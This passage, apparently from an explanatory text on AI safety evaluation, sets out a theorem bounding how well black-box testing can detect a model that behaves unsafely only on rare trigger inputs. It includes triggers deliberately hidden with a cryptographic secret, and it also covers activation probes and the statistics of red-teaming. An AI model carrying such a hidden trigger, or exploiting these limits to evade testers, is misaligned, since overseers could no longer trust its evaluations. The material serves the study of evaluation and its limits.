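The training set has to include the rare kind of prompt, even though the later evaluations don't. The held-out passwords were new, but the prompts used to extract them were of the same kinds as those in the training set. The method can therefore help a developer who knows about a rare danger and wants small evaluations to reflect it. It hasn't been shown to work for a kind of request that is missing from both the training set and the evaluations.

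### What tests of outputs can't reveal

Missing kinds of input also lead to a mathematical limit. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) considers *black-box* tests, in which the tester sees only the model's outputs. Suppose the model behaves differently on a set of inputs called the *trigger*, which makes up at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs but at least a share $\delta$ of the inputs in use. The trigger could be something hidden that a developer or an attacker planted, or it could be snowy scenes for a car tested mostly in dry weather.

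The theorem compares two models that give identical outputs except on the trigger, where one is safe and the other isn't. If none of the tester's $m$ random inputs belongs to the trigger, she can't tell which model she has. Let $L$ be the difference in average loss between trigger inputs and others for the unsafe model. Then for any way of turning the test results into an estimate of the expected loss in use, there is a model for which the average error is at least

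$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

Suppose the trigger appears in 1 in 100,000 test inputs and 10% of inputs in use, and the unsafe model always fails on it. With 3,000 tests, the tester has a 97% chance of seeing no trigger inputs. The expected loss in use is 10% for the unsafe model and 0 for the safe one. Whatever number she reports after a test with no trigger inputs, her errors for the two models add up to at least 10 points, so they average at least 5. Allowing for the 3% chance that she sees the trigger, the average error is at least 4.9 points. Srivastava's formula gives 2.4 points, so it is a correct lower bound but could be twice as high.

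She needs about $3/\varepsilon$ random tests, or 300,000 in this example, to have a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once. This is the zero-failure bound applied to the trigger instead of to failures.

The theorem assumes that the tester draws her inputs at random, has no inputs from actual use and learns nothing about the danger from other inputs. The last assumption excludes the near misses that Jones and colleagues rely on. If a model's scores rise gradually as requests get closer to the trigger, a tester can do better than the theorem suggests. She can also do better by choosing her inputs, for example by collecting snow scenes if she thinks snow might cause failures.

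Srivastava also proves a much weaker limit for testers who choose each input based on earlier results. The error is at least $(\varepsilon L/4)(1-m\varepsilon)$, or only about 0.0002 percentage points in the example. Because the proof places the trigger at random, the trigger is on average as rare in use as in testing. The result therefore doesn't show that such a tester could miss a danger that is common in use.

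To get that stronger result, Srivastava assumes that certain cryptographic functions exist and that whoever activates the behaviour holds a secret the tester lacks. Under these assumptions, no tester with realistic computing power could distinguish the safe model from the unsafe one with more than a negligible advantage. The result applies to deliberately hidden behaviour and gives no reason to expect that ordinary failures are equally hard to find.

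A *probe*, which is a measurement of the model's activations, can help a tester estimate the expected loss in use if it detects the trigger. By Srivastava's calculation, if the probe is right on 90% of trigger inputs and 90% of other inputs, about 62,000 samples are enough to estimate that loss to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. But the tester first needs a probe that detects a trigger she may never have seen.

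The same limits apply to *red-teaming*, in which people or programs try to make a model fail. The Alignment Research Center suggests treating a red team as a process that produces inputs and asking how likely that process is to find a failure. If 3,000 independent attempts find no failures, then by the zero-failure bound, the success rate of further attempts of the same kind is at most about 0.1%, but the bound does not apply to attackers who use other methods.

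The attempts may not be independent either. Suppose the red team tried 30 strategies with 100 prompts each, and whether an attempt works depends almost entirely on the strategy. The 3,000 attempts then provide little more information than 30 independent ones. Even if the 30 strategies were a random sample of the strategies attackers use, up to about 10% of those strategies could still work.
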